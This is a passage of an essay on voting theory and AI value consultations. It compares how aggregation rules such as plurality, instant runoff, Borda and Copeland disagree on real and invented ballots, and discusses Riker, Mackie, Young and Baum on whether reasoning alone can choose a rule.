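| Anthropic's public constitution | No published recount | List of principles | GAC; a simple agreement share is the alternative | Unknown |
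| Remesh answers about protest | Yes | List of answers | Approval, bridging, diversity, proportional rules | Yes, with the clearest differences on controversial questions |
| Contested Polis statements | Yes | List of 5 to 10 | Approval, proportional approval voting | Approval failed a proportionality test in 38% of cases |
| Inclusive.AI and the debate study | No, different people | One of four policies | Weighted and quadratic voting | Same leader in all three comparisons with equal tokens, judging by average shares |
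| Principles that conflict | Yes | One of two answers | Majority vote, priority vote | In about one pair in six or seven |
| CoVal | Yes | Set of acceptable answers | Majority threshold, minority veto | In 16% to 32% of the prompts studied |
| Moral Machine country models | Yes | Order of each pair | Ordinary average, angular mean | In about one comparison in 6,000 |
| Freedman's simulated juries | Yes | One answer | Plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Copeland | The usual winner changed in 4 of 12 cases |
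| Burlington, 2009 | Yes | One mayor | Plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Condorcet | Three different winners |
| Alaska, 2022 | Yes | One representative | The same four | Two different winners |
| France, 2007 | No, same people with a new ballot | One president | Official first round, approval | The estimated leader changed |
| France, 2002 and 2012 | No, same people with a new ballot | One president | Official first round, approval | The leader stayed the same |

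Eight of these cases apply different rules to identical votes, and only the Moral Machine averages almost always agreed. These cases can't show how often rules disagree in general, because researchers picked Burlington and Alaska for their odd results, and the Polis and CoVal studies left out popular statements and uncontroversial prompts, on which the rules would have agreed more often. A base rate has to come from large collections of ballots that nobody selected for their results.

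### How often rules pick the same winner

*An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, by Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, summarises the early collections of election data, which came from professional bodies. Chamberlin and colleagues applied six rules to five American Psychological Association elections, each with 11,000 to 15,000 ballots, and only plurality regularly gave a different result. Felsenthal, Maoz and Rapoport (1993) studied 36 votes in European unions and professional organisations and also found that most rules agreed closely, except plurality. Regenwetter and colleagues found the same agreement in later American Psychological Association elections.

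The best evidence on public elections comes from *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023), which covers 182 elections in which nobody had a first-round majority. All but one had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate in 179 of the 181. The exceptions were Burlington and Alaska. The paper leaves out at least 100 elections with a first-round majority, in which plurality, instant runoff and head-to-head votes always agree. Counting those, instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in less than 1% of elections.

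Graham-Squire and McCune also describe work by Regenwetter's and Popov's groups, who generated tens of thousands of artificial elections from the psychologists' ballots. In those elections too, instant runoff very rarely failed to elect the Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) covers 538 American elections. Of the 536 that had a Condorcet winner, instant runoff elected someone else in two. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* reports that instant runoff and Condorcet methods agreed "an overwhelming amount of the time" across about 4,000 real elections, about 2,000 of them political.

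Plurality disagrees with instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods more often than they disagree with each other. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, Bunney led McCarthy by 118,690 first-place votes to 92,208 when three candidates remained, so a plurality count of those three would have elected Bunney. McCarthy won the final instant-runoff round by 136,346 to 132,292 and was also the Condorcet winner.

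Mattei and colleagues built elections from Netflix film ratings to get a much larger sample than government elections could supply. Each election had three or four films as candidates and at least 350 voters, who were the users who had given each of those films a different rating. There were 14.0 million three-film elections and 11.4 million four-film elections. When there was a Condorcet winner, plurality, the Borda count and a repeated form of instant runoff each elected it about 95% of the time, so any two of these rules must have picked the same film in at least about 90% of those elections. Many of the elections share films and users, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent elections would. Mattei and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving out users who rated two films equally may have made Condorcet winners more common.

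Agreement is lower in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which uses more varied data, such as Formula 1 and Tour de France results, Spotify charts and rankings of cities. Plurality and the Borda count picked the same winner least often, in 74% of elections, and instant runoff and the two-option runoff did so most often, in 96%. A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of the elections. In the rest, agreement was 27 to 48 percentage points lower for every pair of rules except the two runoffs, which still agreed 82% of the time.

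The study attributes the general agreement mainly to the rules' shared tendency to elect Condorcet winners. This explains the results well for most pairs, but less well for plurality and the Borda count. The published figures imply that these two rules disagreed in about a fifth of the elections that had a Condorcet winner. Such elections are so common that they account for 60% to 70% of all disagreement between the two.

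### Agreement on the whole order

Rules that elect the same winner can still rank the other candidates differently. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) compares five rules on the 2022 ballots from Renfrewshire Ward 2, in Scotland. All five put the same candidate first, but they put three different candidates second. If the ward had filled two seats from the top of each ranking, the choice of rule would have determined which of three pairs was elected.

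Mattei and colleagues write that the Borda count and repeated instant runoff agreed with Copeland about 98% of the time, and plurality about 92% with three films and 87% with four. These figures appear to be average rank correlations rather than shares of elections. With three films, the smallest change, swapping two adjacent films, lowers the correlation to 0.5. An average of 0.98 therefore means that at most 4% of the rankings differed from Copeland's, compared with at most 16% for plurality, which averaged 0.92.

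In the more varied data, the rules produced much less similar orders. Average correlations exceeded 0.5 only among the Borda count, Copeland and the Kemeny rule, which picks the order with the fewest disagreements with individual ballots. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* partly attributes this to the small number of voters per option. If 20 people rank 15 options, at least a few options will probably get no first places, and plurality cannot rank those against each other.

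People also tend to know or care less about the options they rank low. Felsenthal and colleagues, and later Mattei and colleagues, found more majority cycles among the lower options than at the top. McCune and McCune give two examples from New York City's 2021 council primaries, each with a Condorcet winner but a majority cycle among some of the losing candidates. A developer who needs only the best answer can ignore such a cycle, but one who trains a reward model needs scores for the losing answers too.

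### Filling several places

In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) compared rules that choose several options. They generated 25,000 profiles of 50 voters for each combination of opinion model, number of options and number of places to fill. They also used a small set of real rankings, including 22 profiles with seven options. Where a rule needed approvals, they assumed each voter approved as many top-ranked options as there were places.

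The table gives the average difference between two rules' choices from seven options. For lists of up to three, this is the share of places that the rules fill differently. For longer lists, it is the share of rejected options that differ. (The caption in the paper describes a difference of 1 as maximal overlap, but by the formula it means the least possible overlap.)

| Rules compared | Generated profiles | Real profiles |
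|---|---|---|
| Most approved, proportional approval voting | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Most approved, Borda | 24.8% | 15.4% |
| Most approved, single transferable vote | 35.9% | 25.4% |
| Borda, most first places | 46.3% | 42.2% |
| Most approved, maximum coverage | 48.7% | 45.8% |
| Most approved, maximum coverage with a better tie-break | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Most approved, random choice | 71.4% | 73.2% |

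The single transferable vote, which extends instant runoff to several seats, gave noticeably different lists from the most-approved rule, but proportional approval voting hardly differed from it. The averages understate how much proportional approval voting differs on longer lists, because they include lists with one place, where it is identical to the most-approved rule. But the difference was probably small mainly because few of these profiles had large blocs with separate favourites. Proportional approval voting made a much bigger difference in the combined votes from two opposed Reddit forums, which did have such blocs.

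The two coverage rows differ only in how they break ties. Many lists give everyone at least one approved option, and the basic coverage rule picks among them using an arbitrary order. The other version picks the list that gives the most people a second approved option. On the real profiles, this change removes about three quarters of the difference between the coverage rule and the most-approved rule. The tie-breaking method, which an organiser might leave to a programmer, can therefore affect a list more than the choice between two well-known rules.

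### How many orders one profile can produce

Large collections show what usually happens, and a theorem by the mathematician Donald Saari gives the extreme case for point systems, which Berker and colleagues call positional scoring rules. Under these rules, a ballot gives 1 point to its first choice, 0 to its last, and from 0 to 1 point to each of the others, never more to a lower place than to a higher one. Plurality gives a point only to the first choice, and the Borda count spaces the points evenly.

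Saari proved that with *n* options, a single profile can produce as many as

*n*! − (*n* − 1)!

different orders without ties, depending only on the points. Here *n*! is the number of possible orders, so the formula gives 4 of the 6 orders for three options, 18 of the 24 for four, and 3,265,920 of the 3,628,800 for ten.

If there are three options, and first place earns 1 point, second place *s* points and third place none, an option's total is its number of first places plus *s* times its number of second places. This total traces a straight line as *s* rises from 0 to 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so three options have at most three crossings. The order changes only at a crossing, so at most four orders are possible.

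Twenty voters are enough to produce all four. In this invented profile, three people rank A, B, C; six rank A, C, B; one ranks B, A, C; six rank B, C, A; and four rank C, B, A.

| Points for second place | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 9 | 7 | 4 | A, B, C |
| 0.4 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 | B, A, C |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 16 | C, B, A |

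Every option wins under some point system. But Saari's number is a maximum, and many profiles give the same order under every point system. For example, if everyone submits the same ranking, no choice of points can reverse any part of it.

### What makes disagreement more likely

The evidence for the predictors below comes mostly from simple proofs, worked examples and a few elections. It shows how each predictor can make the rules disagree, but not how much each contributes to disagreement in practice.

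**Narrow leads and many options.** If more than half the voters put the same option first, plurality, both kinds of runoff and head-to-head votes all elect it, but the Borda count may not. Suppose 60 people rank A, C, B and 40 rank C, B, A. C wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120, because the minority puts A last while the majority puts C second. With *n* options, an option is certain to win the Borda count only if it gets more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of the first places. That threshold is two thirds with three options and 90% with ten, so as options are added, the rules can disagree even when the leader has a larger majority.

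Burlington and Alaska both had three strong candidates, none close to a majority. In Alaska, Begich received 5,163 fewer first-choice votes than Palin, a gap of less than 3% of the ballots. With a modest change in first choices, instant runoff would have eliminated Palin instead and elected Begich, the Condorcet winner.

Rules are more likely to disagree when a compromise option has few first places. With three options, instant runoff can miss a Condorcet winner only by eliminating it in the first round, since the Condorcet winner would beat either rival in the final. That can happen only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first places, as Montroll did among Burlington's last three and Begich did in Alaska. Plurality misses the Condorcet winner whenever any other option has more first places, even if the Condorcet winner doesn't have the fewest.

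Adding a near-copy of an option can hurt that option under one rule and help it under another. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer X to Y, so every rule elects X. If the organisers add a near-copy of X and 29 of those 60 people rank it first, Y wins under plurality with 40 first places to X's 31, but instant runoff still elects X. If the organisers instead add a near-copy of Y that everyone ranks just below Y, Y wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120, but plurality still elects X.

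When a group is choosing a list and splits into two blocs that approve none of the same options, only a proportional rule gives the smaller bloc its share of places. Choosing the most-approved options gives every place to the larger bloc, so the two lists differ in about 40% of places after a 60–40 split and 10% after a 90–10 split. For a single winner, whether the rules disagree depends on how each bloc ranks the other's favourite and on whether the blocs share a second choice.

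A measure of average disagreement can miss such blocs. In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) propose dividing voters into two like-minded groups and comparing agreement within the groups with agreement among all voters. A large gap indicates polarisation. This would be a better measure for Freedman's juries than the average correlation between jurors. But even a good polarisation index would not show whether the ballot includes a compromise that both camps like.

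### Random ballots and real ones

Many simulations assume that every possible ranking is equally likely, which is called impartial culture. Under this assumption, about 9% of large elections with three options have no Condorcet winner, and the share rises with more options. Fewer than 0.4% of the four-film Netflix elections had a majority cycle, even counting cycles among the losing films.

Random ballots exaggerate disagreement because they make almost every contest close. If 1,000 people rank two options at random, the winner's share will usually be less than 52%. Different rules can then pick different winners in many of these near-ties. Real voters share information, tastes and loyalties, which give some options a clear lead. Mattei and colleagues found little support in their data for many of the standard models. They also suggest that random models explain why rules elected the Condorcet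 winner much less often in Merrill's earlier simulations than in the Netflix data.

Survey-based simulations are more realistic and can show the direction in which rules differ. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses an American political survey. In its simulations, plurality tends to elect more extreme candidates than the ranked methods do, while the Borda count often elects someone closer to the median voter than instant runoff or Condorcet methods do.

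### From elections to questions about AI values

Rates of disagreement between rules in public elections probably understate the rates in AI consultations. Public elections usually have many voters and few serious candidates, whereas each CoVal prompt had four answers and about 15 voters, and Anthropic's consultation had 275 statements with about 139 votes each. *BallotRank* reports a Condorcet winner in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service, compared with more than 98% of American and Scottish elections. The polls generally had more options and far fewer voters than the elections. Small groups also tie more often, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle.

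Having more options doesn't always produce this result. In *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, Hansen used Yahoo users' ratings to build elections among seven musical artists, and few lacked a Condorcet winner. Those elections had very large electorates, so the number of voters per option may matter more than the number of options.

Options also reach the ballot differently. Political parties have reasons not to run two nearly identical candidates, but a language model asked for ten answers may well produce several that are almost the same. It can also write compromises that many people accept but few would rank first, and plurality and instant runoff tend to reject such options. Organisers can merge duplicates, as Anthropic did, but deciding what to merge is a judgement that affects the result.

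Missing votes are common in elections too. In 95 of the 182 elections Graham-Squire and McCune studied, the winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast, because many voters had ranked neither finalist. This happened in 79% of elections where the ballot had too few spaces to rank everyone, and in 35% of the others. Polis participants typically see less than a fifth of the statements, so a recount of their votes depends much more than an election recount on how researchers fill in the missing votes.

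Much of the data used to train chatbots consists of comparisons between two answers, and some rules cannot be applied to such data. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, give an example of two populations that rank three options. In the first, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* last, and half do the reverse. Every pairwise vote is a 50–50 tie in both populations, but *b* gets a third of the first places in the first population and none in the second. Pairwise totals are therefore not enough to calculate plurality or instant-runoff results, though they are enough for Borda and Copeland.

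The type of ballot may matter more if language models vote in place of people. In *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), models imitated individual voters, including residents of Aarau, Switzerland, who were choosing local projects to fund. People's choices were 97.1% consistent across ballot types, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini and 72.1% for GPT-3.5, though newer models may do better. The aggregation rule affected how much these errors changed the collective result. Under two proportional rules, the models' ballots gave results about 70% consistent with those from people's ballots, well above the figure for a rule that funds the most popular projects. This advantage shrank but remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects.

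Even so, rules may disagree less often in some AI consultations than in an ordinary election. In Anthropic's, for example, GAC and a simple agreement share could disagree only about which popular statements to include. Researchers could estimate disagreement over single answers more directly by applying plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland to CoVal's published rankings for all 986 prompts and counting how often the winner changes.

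## What disagreement between rules shows about choosing a rule by reasoning

Reasonable aggregation rules sometimes give different results on the same real ballots. This looks like trouble for anyone who hopes to find the right procedure by thinking about fairness in general terms. The argument has four steps:

1. Reasoning supplies axioms that a good rule should satisfy.
2. Several rules are compatible with the axioms that people can defend.
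3. Those rules give different results on some real ballots.
4. So reasoning alone does not determine the result.

The conclusion is about the choice of rule. Its literal meaning is almost trivial, because there is no result until people have voted. But even with all the ballots, a developer could not determine by reasoning which result to accept. Some writers go further and infer from similar facts that collective decisions have no meaning.

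### What axioms can exclude

Axioms can narrow the choice of rule considerably in the example with 55 voters and five chatbot policies. Suppose a developer decides, before seeing any ballots, that an option that loses to every other option head-to-head should never win, and that extra support should never make an option lose. Plurality violates the first condition because it elects policy A, which loses all four of its head-to-head contests. Instant runoff and the two-option runoff violate the second. The Borda count and Copeland satisfy both, so only their winners, D and E, remain.

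Further axioms don't settle the choice between the two remaining rules, Borda and Copeland. Borda fails the condition that a rule should elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Copeland fails the condition that if two groups voting separately choose the same option, that option should still win when their ballots are combined. H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that no rule for choosing winners can satisfy both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a four-candidate election that is similarly hard to settle. It rules out one candidate because every voter prefers a particular rival, and is eventually left with two candidates, each with good arguments in its favour.

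Defenders of instant runoff can also start from the condition that ranking a second choice should never hurt a voter's first choice. Instant runoff satisfies this condition, while Borda and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner violate it. Several rules therefore remain defensible, but which ones depends on the conditions people start with.

The axioms are less certain than the argument suggests. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) that, unlike the axioms of geometry, they are controversial and have exceptions. A condition can look reasonable in general terms and lose its appeal once people see what it requires. For example, Mackie cites experiments in which almost all the participants rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, when they faced concrete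 choices.

### Why disagreement is not enough

If two thermometers in the same room read 19 and 23 degrees, the disagreement proves only that at least one of them is wrong. The room still has a temperature, and one thermometer may be accurate. Someone could find out which by putting both in melting ice.

If two aggregation rules disagree, with Borda electing D and Copeland electing E, one of the results may still be correct, or there may still be a good reason to prefer one. Ruling this out would require a separate argument that nothing else can decide between the rules. The survival of several rules gives that conclusion some support, but only relative to the axioms proposed so far, and a decisive consideration need not be an axiom.

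Disagreement between the remaining rules shows that the choice among them can change the result. If they all gave the same result on every set of ballots, a developer could pick any of them.

The comparison with thermometers holds only if there is something to measure. A room has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, but it is much less clear that 55 people have a collective opinion before someone counts their votes.

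### Riker's case against a popular will

The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that voting cannot reveal such an opinion. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* (2014), a review of Riker's work, quotes central passages. Riker imagines an observer, Zeus, who knows every voter's true tastes. Even Zeus could not predict the group's choice "unless he also knew the method of aggregation". He adds that every method violates some reasonable standard of fairness. He concludes that the group's choice is sometimes "as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as an expression of what people want, and that we usually cannot be sure when.

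Riker called such results arbitrary. According to *Can populism be defended*, he meant that they cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random or unpredictable. He was criticizing "populism", the view that policy should follow the will of the people. Ingham (2013) quotes him in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* as saying that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

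Riker still valued elections as a way to remove officials. This defence of voting does not apply to a one-off consultation on a chatbot's constitution, because the consultation elects nobody whom the public could later vote out. If Riker was right, the consultation would therefore have little point.

But his example proves less than he thought, because Zeus needs to know the method only when the plausible methods disagree. In the consultation about eating beef, answer A won under plurality, instant runoff, Borda and head-to-head majorities, so Zeus could have predicted the winner knowing only that the organisers would use one of these four rules. The argument applies at most to ballots like the 55 rankings, which produce different winners under different rules.

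Riker's claim that we rarely know when this happens is stronger for ordinary elections. In Romania's 2009 presidential election, Basescu beat Geoana in the runoff by 50.33% to 49.66%. Warren Smith compared head-to-head polls from the campaign. Antonescu and Oprescu, who both missed the runoff, each beat Basescu in the polls but lost to Geoana, who lost to Basescu. Smith put the probability of at least one majority cycle above 99%, and estimated that Oprescu would probably have won under approval voting. Kurrild-Klitgaard notes that different uncontroversial methods might have elected Basescu, Geoana or Oprescu. The evidence is shaky, since polls taken at different times can produce an apparent cycle if opinion shifts between them. The official ballots could not have settled the question, because voters could name only one candidate in the first round.

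Organisers of an AI consultation can avoid much of this uncertainty by collecting and publishing full rankings. Anyone can then check whether the rules give different results, though not whether people would have voted differently under another rule.

### Two replies to Riker

Riker assumed that a populist must define the will of the people as whatever voting produces, so two results from one electorate would mean two popular wills. In a 1986 reply, which Mackie summarises, Coleman and Ferejohn argued that a populist can treat a vote as imperfect evidence of something independent of it, such as the common good. Imperfect evidence may support a range of results instead of a single one. Joshua Cohen, another critic, wrote the same year that he could not think of any theorist who held the view Riker was attacking.

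On this account, the width of the range is what matters. Mackie imagines an election with two leading candidates and two fringe candidates, in which a counting error makes the wrong leading candidate win. People would be disappointed, but they would be outraged if a fringe candidate won. In Burlington, the three candidates who won under different rules were the three strongest, and no rule came close to electing the Green candidate, James Simpson. In Freedman's simulations, the mixed juries had a much wider range on women's rights, from keeping women out of politics to giving them the vote.

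Mackie accepts most of this reply but does not think it defeats Riker. If every rule gave a different result, votes would be poor evidence of anything. Mackie's own answer is that common rules diverge in contrived examples but tend to agree when applied to real preferences. The abstract of *Democracy Defended* (Mackie, 2003) makes the general claim that problems such as cycling and strategic voting are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter for the value of democracy.

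Large collections of election results mostly support Mackie's claim that voting rules usually pick the same single winner, with plurality as the exception. But agreement is weaker for full rankings, for lists and for small groups with many options, which are common in AI consultations. Riker gave a real example of this kind, in which scientists ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Two voting methods picked one set of trajectories, two others picked another, and plurality would have picked a third.

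Mackie also proposes two principles that a democratic rule should satisfy. Equality gives each person's preference the same weight, and centrality requires a result as close as is practical to what the most people would choose. Both are plausible, but an example in *Democracy Defended* shows that they do not always identify a winner.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | B | C |
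| 35 | C | B | A |
| 14 | B | C | A |

A beats each rival by 51 to 49, but B wins the Borda count, with 114 points to A's 102 and C's 84. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 49 people put A last. Equality and centrality are compatible with treating either A, which a bare majority prefers, or B, which nobody puts last, as the centre. A developer with such a profile would still have to choose between them, even though such profiles are rare.

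The dispute also concerns whether the argument helps justify dictatorship. Mackie recalls meeting someone in graduate school who thought Arrow and Riker had shown that democracy was arbitrary, and that China therefore needed paternalistic rule by the Communist Party. *Public Choice Defended*, a critical review of Mackie's book, replies that scholars who call democracy incoherent usually mean that it can move between outcomes that could each win majority support, whereas a dictator is almost sure to impose rules that no majority would accept. If so, even a defender of Riker's tradition can accept that voting excludes many outcomes.

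### Rules as estimates of a correct answer

Young treated disagreement between rules like disagreement between instruments measuring the same thing. He assumed that the options have a correct order and that each ballot is a noisy estimate of it. The best rule is then the one most likely to recover that order, and which rule that is depends on the kinds of mistakes voters make.

Condorcet's jury theorem covers the simplest case, a choice between two options. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong.

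With more options, suppose each voter compares every pair and gets each comparison right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For any proposed order *R*,

probability of the ballots if *R* is correct ∝ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]^(number of pairwise votes that agree with *R*)

When *p* is above one half, the most probable order is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes, and the Kemeny rule picks this order. But an organiser who needs only the best option should add up, for each option, the probabilities of all the orders that rank it first. Depending on *p*, the option with the highest total can differ from the one at the top of the Kemeny order.

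Whether to prefer Borda or Condorcet here depends on how reliable the voters are. If all 120 orders are equally likely beforehand, the calculation for the 55 ballots makes D most likely to be the best policy when *p* is between 50% and about 52.4%, and E when *p* is higher. At 60%, E is about one and a half times as likely as D. When voters are barely better than chance, any single order is weak evidence, and the best guide is an option's total support across its contests, which is what the Borda count uses. When voters are more accurate, most of the probability goes to the order E, D, C, B, A, which starts with the Condorcet winner.

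That question is partly empirical, and reasoning about fairness cannot answer it. Researchers could estimate *p* by giving the same people similar questions with known answers. They would also need to check whether errors are independent, since people who read the same misleading article may all make the same mistake. The model also assumes that each person's comparisons are independent of one another, but someone who ranks five options has to keep those comparisons consistent. Some common rules do not give the best estimate under any model of independent errors.

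In practice, the choice may matter less than the model suggests. According to Mackie, Young thought that the Borda count and the Kemeny rule would both track the truth well and usually give nearly identical results. List and Goodin, using other methods, found that even plurality voting tracks the truth fairly well, though somewhat worse than its main rivals.

The harder problem is that measuring *p* requires correct answers, which questions about AI values may not have. Some consultations include factual questions, such as whether an answer gives accurate medical information, but nobody has an answer key for whether a chatbot should give its own verdict on assisted dying. Mackie also doubts that people value voting because it tracks the truth. If a majority and a minority reasonably disagree, they cannot resolve it by giving authority to whichever side is right, because they disagree about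 which side that is.

### Fair procedures

Some philosophers hold that a vote does not need to measure anything. On this view, people who disagree but must act together need a fair way to decide, and the result binds them because of how they reached it. If two friends agree to decide by tossing a coin, the loser cannot object that a roll of dice would have gone the other way.

Jeremy Waldron's version starts from equal respect. As Mackie reports it, a democratic rule gives each person's view the greatest weight possible while giving everyone else's view equal weight. Thomas Christiano also connects the authority of democracy to treating citizens as equals. But Mackie cites him for the view that democracy is valuable for its outcomes as well as its procedure, so it would be too strong to say he thinks a fair rule binds people whatever it produces.

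This position is a good answer to Riker. Two fair rules can give different results without either result being meaningless, provided people adopted one of the rules beforehand. The position is less helpful to someone still choosing a rule. All five rules in the 55-voter example give each person one equal ballot, and so does drawing one ballot at random. Proceduralists who reject the random draw need a further standard, and any standard they add may again allow several rules. Christiano opens *Political Equality* by saying that philosophical thinking about democracy "has not come very far" in spelling out its standards.

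Mackie suggests combining fairness with accuracy, as in criminal trials. People want a trial system that treats all suspects equally and, among those that do, the one that best separates the guilty from the innocent. A group could likewise exclude unfair rules by argument, then use evidence about voters' errors to choose among the rest. This works for questions with correct answers, but when the dispute is over values, it doesn't help choose between A and B in the 51–49 example.

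The philosopher Iason Gabriel took a related position in AI ethics in 2020, arguing that the main task is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. He saw voting as one possible way to find them, along with looking for values that different cultures already share and asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. His approach gives a reason why a developer should not simply impose its own values, but it does not include a rule for counting votes.

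### Decisions that an AI designer cannot avoid

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who follow society's values still have to make three ethical choices of their own: whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to aggregate them.

The way people's values are measured can by itself change the result, before any aggregation rule is applied. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from this person's behaviour would hurry, while one that followed the person's answer about how people ought to drive would save fuel. In 41 studies of how people value the future, the estimated annual discount rate ranged from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that future gains matter more than present ones, and an infinite rate means that future gains don't matter at all. Some of this variation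 reflects differences in what the studies asked about, but Baum attributes much of it to the method of measurement.

Standing, or whose values count, raises similar problems. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future generations cannot vote. A designer cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because the AI would need a group and a method to start from. Baum compares this with women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote by men. People with something to gain can also exploit these decisions, and Baum's later *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* discusses how to counter that.

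Baum concludes that society has no single aggregate ethical view, which weakens the case for basing an AI's ethics on one. This inference has the same gap as Riker's, because methods can produce different aggregates even if one of them is better than the rest. But Baum's more practical point still holds, because designers have to choose a method whether or not a best one exists.

Baum grants that consulting the public reduces the extent to which designers impose their own views, and recounting the ballots under different rules can show by how much. On the 55 ballots, a designer who controlled the rule could obtain any of the five policies. On the beef ballots, all four standard rules would have produced A, so a designer who wanted another result would have had to change who voted or which answers they voted on.

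Baum also finds a tension between two common reasons for consulting the public: people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, and crowds make better decisions than individuals. "Better" requires a standard independent of the crowd, or the claim would be circular. A designer who relies on the wisdom of crowds therefore needs an ethical view in advance, which is what consulting the public was supposed to avoid. Young's approach has the same problem whenever its correct answer is a moral one.

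Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values or considerations, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. The public constitution needed social aggregation to select principles from people's votes, then moral aggregation to weigh those principles against one another. An axiom that suits one task may not suit the other.

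### Can a bad result count against a rule?

John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for reasoning in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, with neither automatically taking priority. Someone who accepts an axiom and then sees it produce a seemingly absurd result can give up the axiom or decide on reflection that the result is acceptable. The experiments on independence of irrelevant alternatives suggest that people revise principles in this way.

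This makes results relevant to the choice of rule, but not every unwelcome result is evidence against a rule. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the people who wrote to it and was soon producing obscenities. Microsoft probably did not intend this as a way of learning ethics, but Seth Baum treats it as a case of aggregation in which people could in effect "vote early and often". A small, persistent group had far more influence than everyone else.

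The obscenities drew attention to the rule's fault, which was to give persistent users too much influence. The rule would have had the same fault if those users had taught Tay to recite poetry. A critic can describe the fault without mentioning which side gained, and would have the same complaint if the sides were reversed, so Tay's behaviour counts against the rule as well as the people who exploited it.

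Suppose that employees at OpenAI hoped the beef consultation would choose answer D, which tells the user that people should definitely stop eating beef. When A wins, they declare that plurality, instant runoff, Borda and head-to-head voting are all defective. Nobody had ranked D first, and most participants had flagged it as unacceptable. The employees can point to no fault in the counting, so rejecting the rules out of disappointment that more people did not share their opinion would be mere partisanship.

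They might still be right about beef. In that case, they should argue that the participants were mistaken or that the company ought to overrule them openly. Neither argument is an objection to how the organisers counted the votes.

Many real complaints fall between these examples. A Republican in Alaska might reject instant runoff both because it elected Peltola, a Democrat, and because Begich would have beaten each rival head-to-head. The second reason is legitimate whatever the speaker's motives, since it could apply to a candidate from any party. One way to test the critic's sincerity is to swap the party labels and ask whether the critic would still reject instant runoff.

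### Testing a rule before and after the winner is known

People can consistently use results from past elections or invented examples to choose a rule while objecting to organisers who look at the results of a decision before choosing the rule for it. Those who test a rule on past or invented cases commit themselves to using it later, when they do not yet know who will benefit. For example, someone who decides from the Burlington ballots that a Condorcet rule is best will have to accept it when it defeats their own favourite.

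An organiser who calculates every result and then announces a rule makes no such commitment. The organiser is really following another aggregation rule, "pick whichever of these winners I like best". The published rule might satisfy excellent axioms, but this one does not treat all voters alike, because it gives the organiser's preference priority over everyone else's. On the 55 ballots it amounts to a dictatorship, because the organiser can get any of the five policies by choosing the right rule. On Burlington's ballots, the organiser could choose among three candidates for mayor.

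Nobody has a stake in an invented case, and people can consider it without knowing which of the voters they would be. Mackie suggests that anyone in that position would want both equality and centrality. But someone inventing cases can make almost any rule look foolish. A fault that appears only in a carefully constructed profile deserves less weight than one that appears regularly, unless its consequences would be terrible. Past ballots give a sense of how often a fault appears, but people often remember who won, and a rule adjusted to suit one famous election may do badly in the next.

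### What reasoning can and cannot settle

Reasoning can narrow the choice of aggregation rule even when rules disagree, so their disagreement doesn't show that reasoning is useless. Mackie points out that there are infinitely many rules, including one that lets the leader decide everything and one that requires a unanimous vote of a party's Central Committee. Arguments about equality exclude these and a great many others. In the chatbot example, two simple conditions reduced five familiar rules to two. Disagreement would show that reasoning is useless only if the remaining rules had nothing in common, but on many real ballots they pick the same winner.

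The argument does support the conclusion that reasoning can rule out some rules but leaves more than one, because defensible axioms conflict. This would be true even if the rules had never disagreed on a real ballot. The recounts also show that the choice among the remaining rules sometimes decides who wins.

The argument also supports the conclusion that reasoning needs facts about the inputs, but only for some purposes. A developer can use facts about the ballots to check whether the remaining choice matters in a particular case. If the aim is accuracy, facts about how people err can favour one rule over another, as the calculation for D and E illustrates. If the aim is to represent every sizeable group on a list, the developer needs to know whether the public divides into blocs, because without blocs a proportional rule may hardly change the list.

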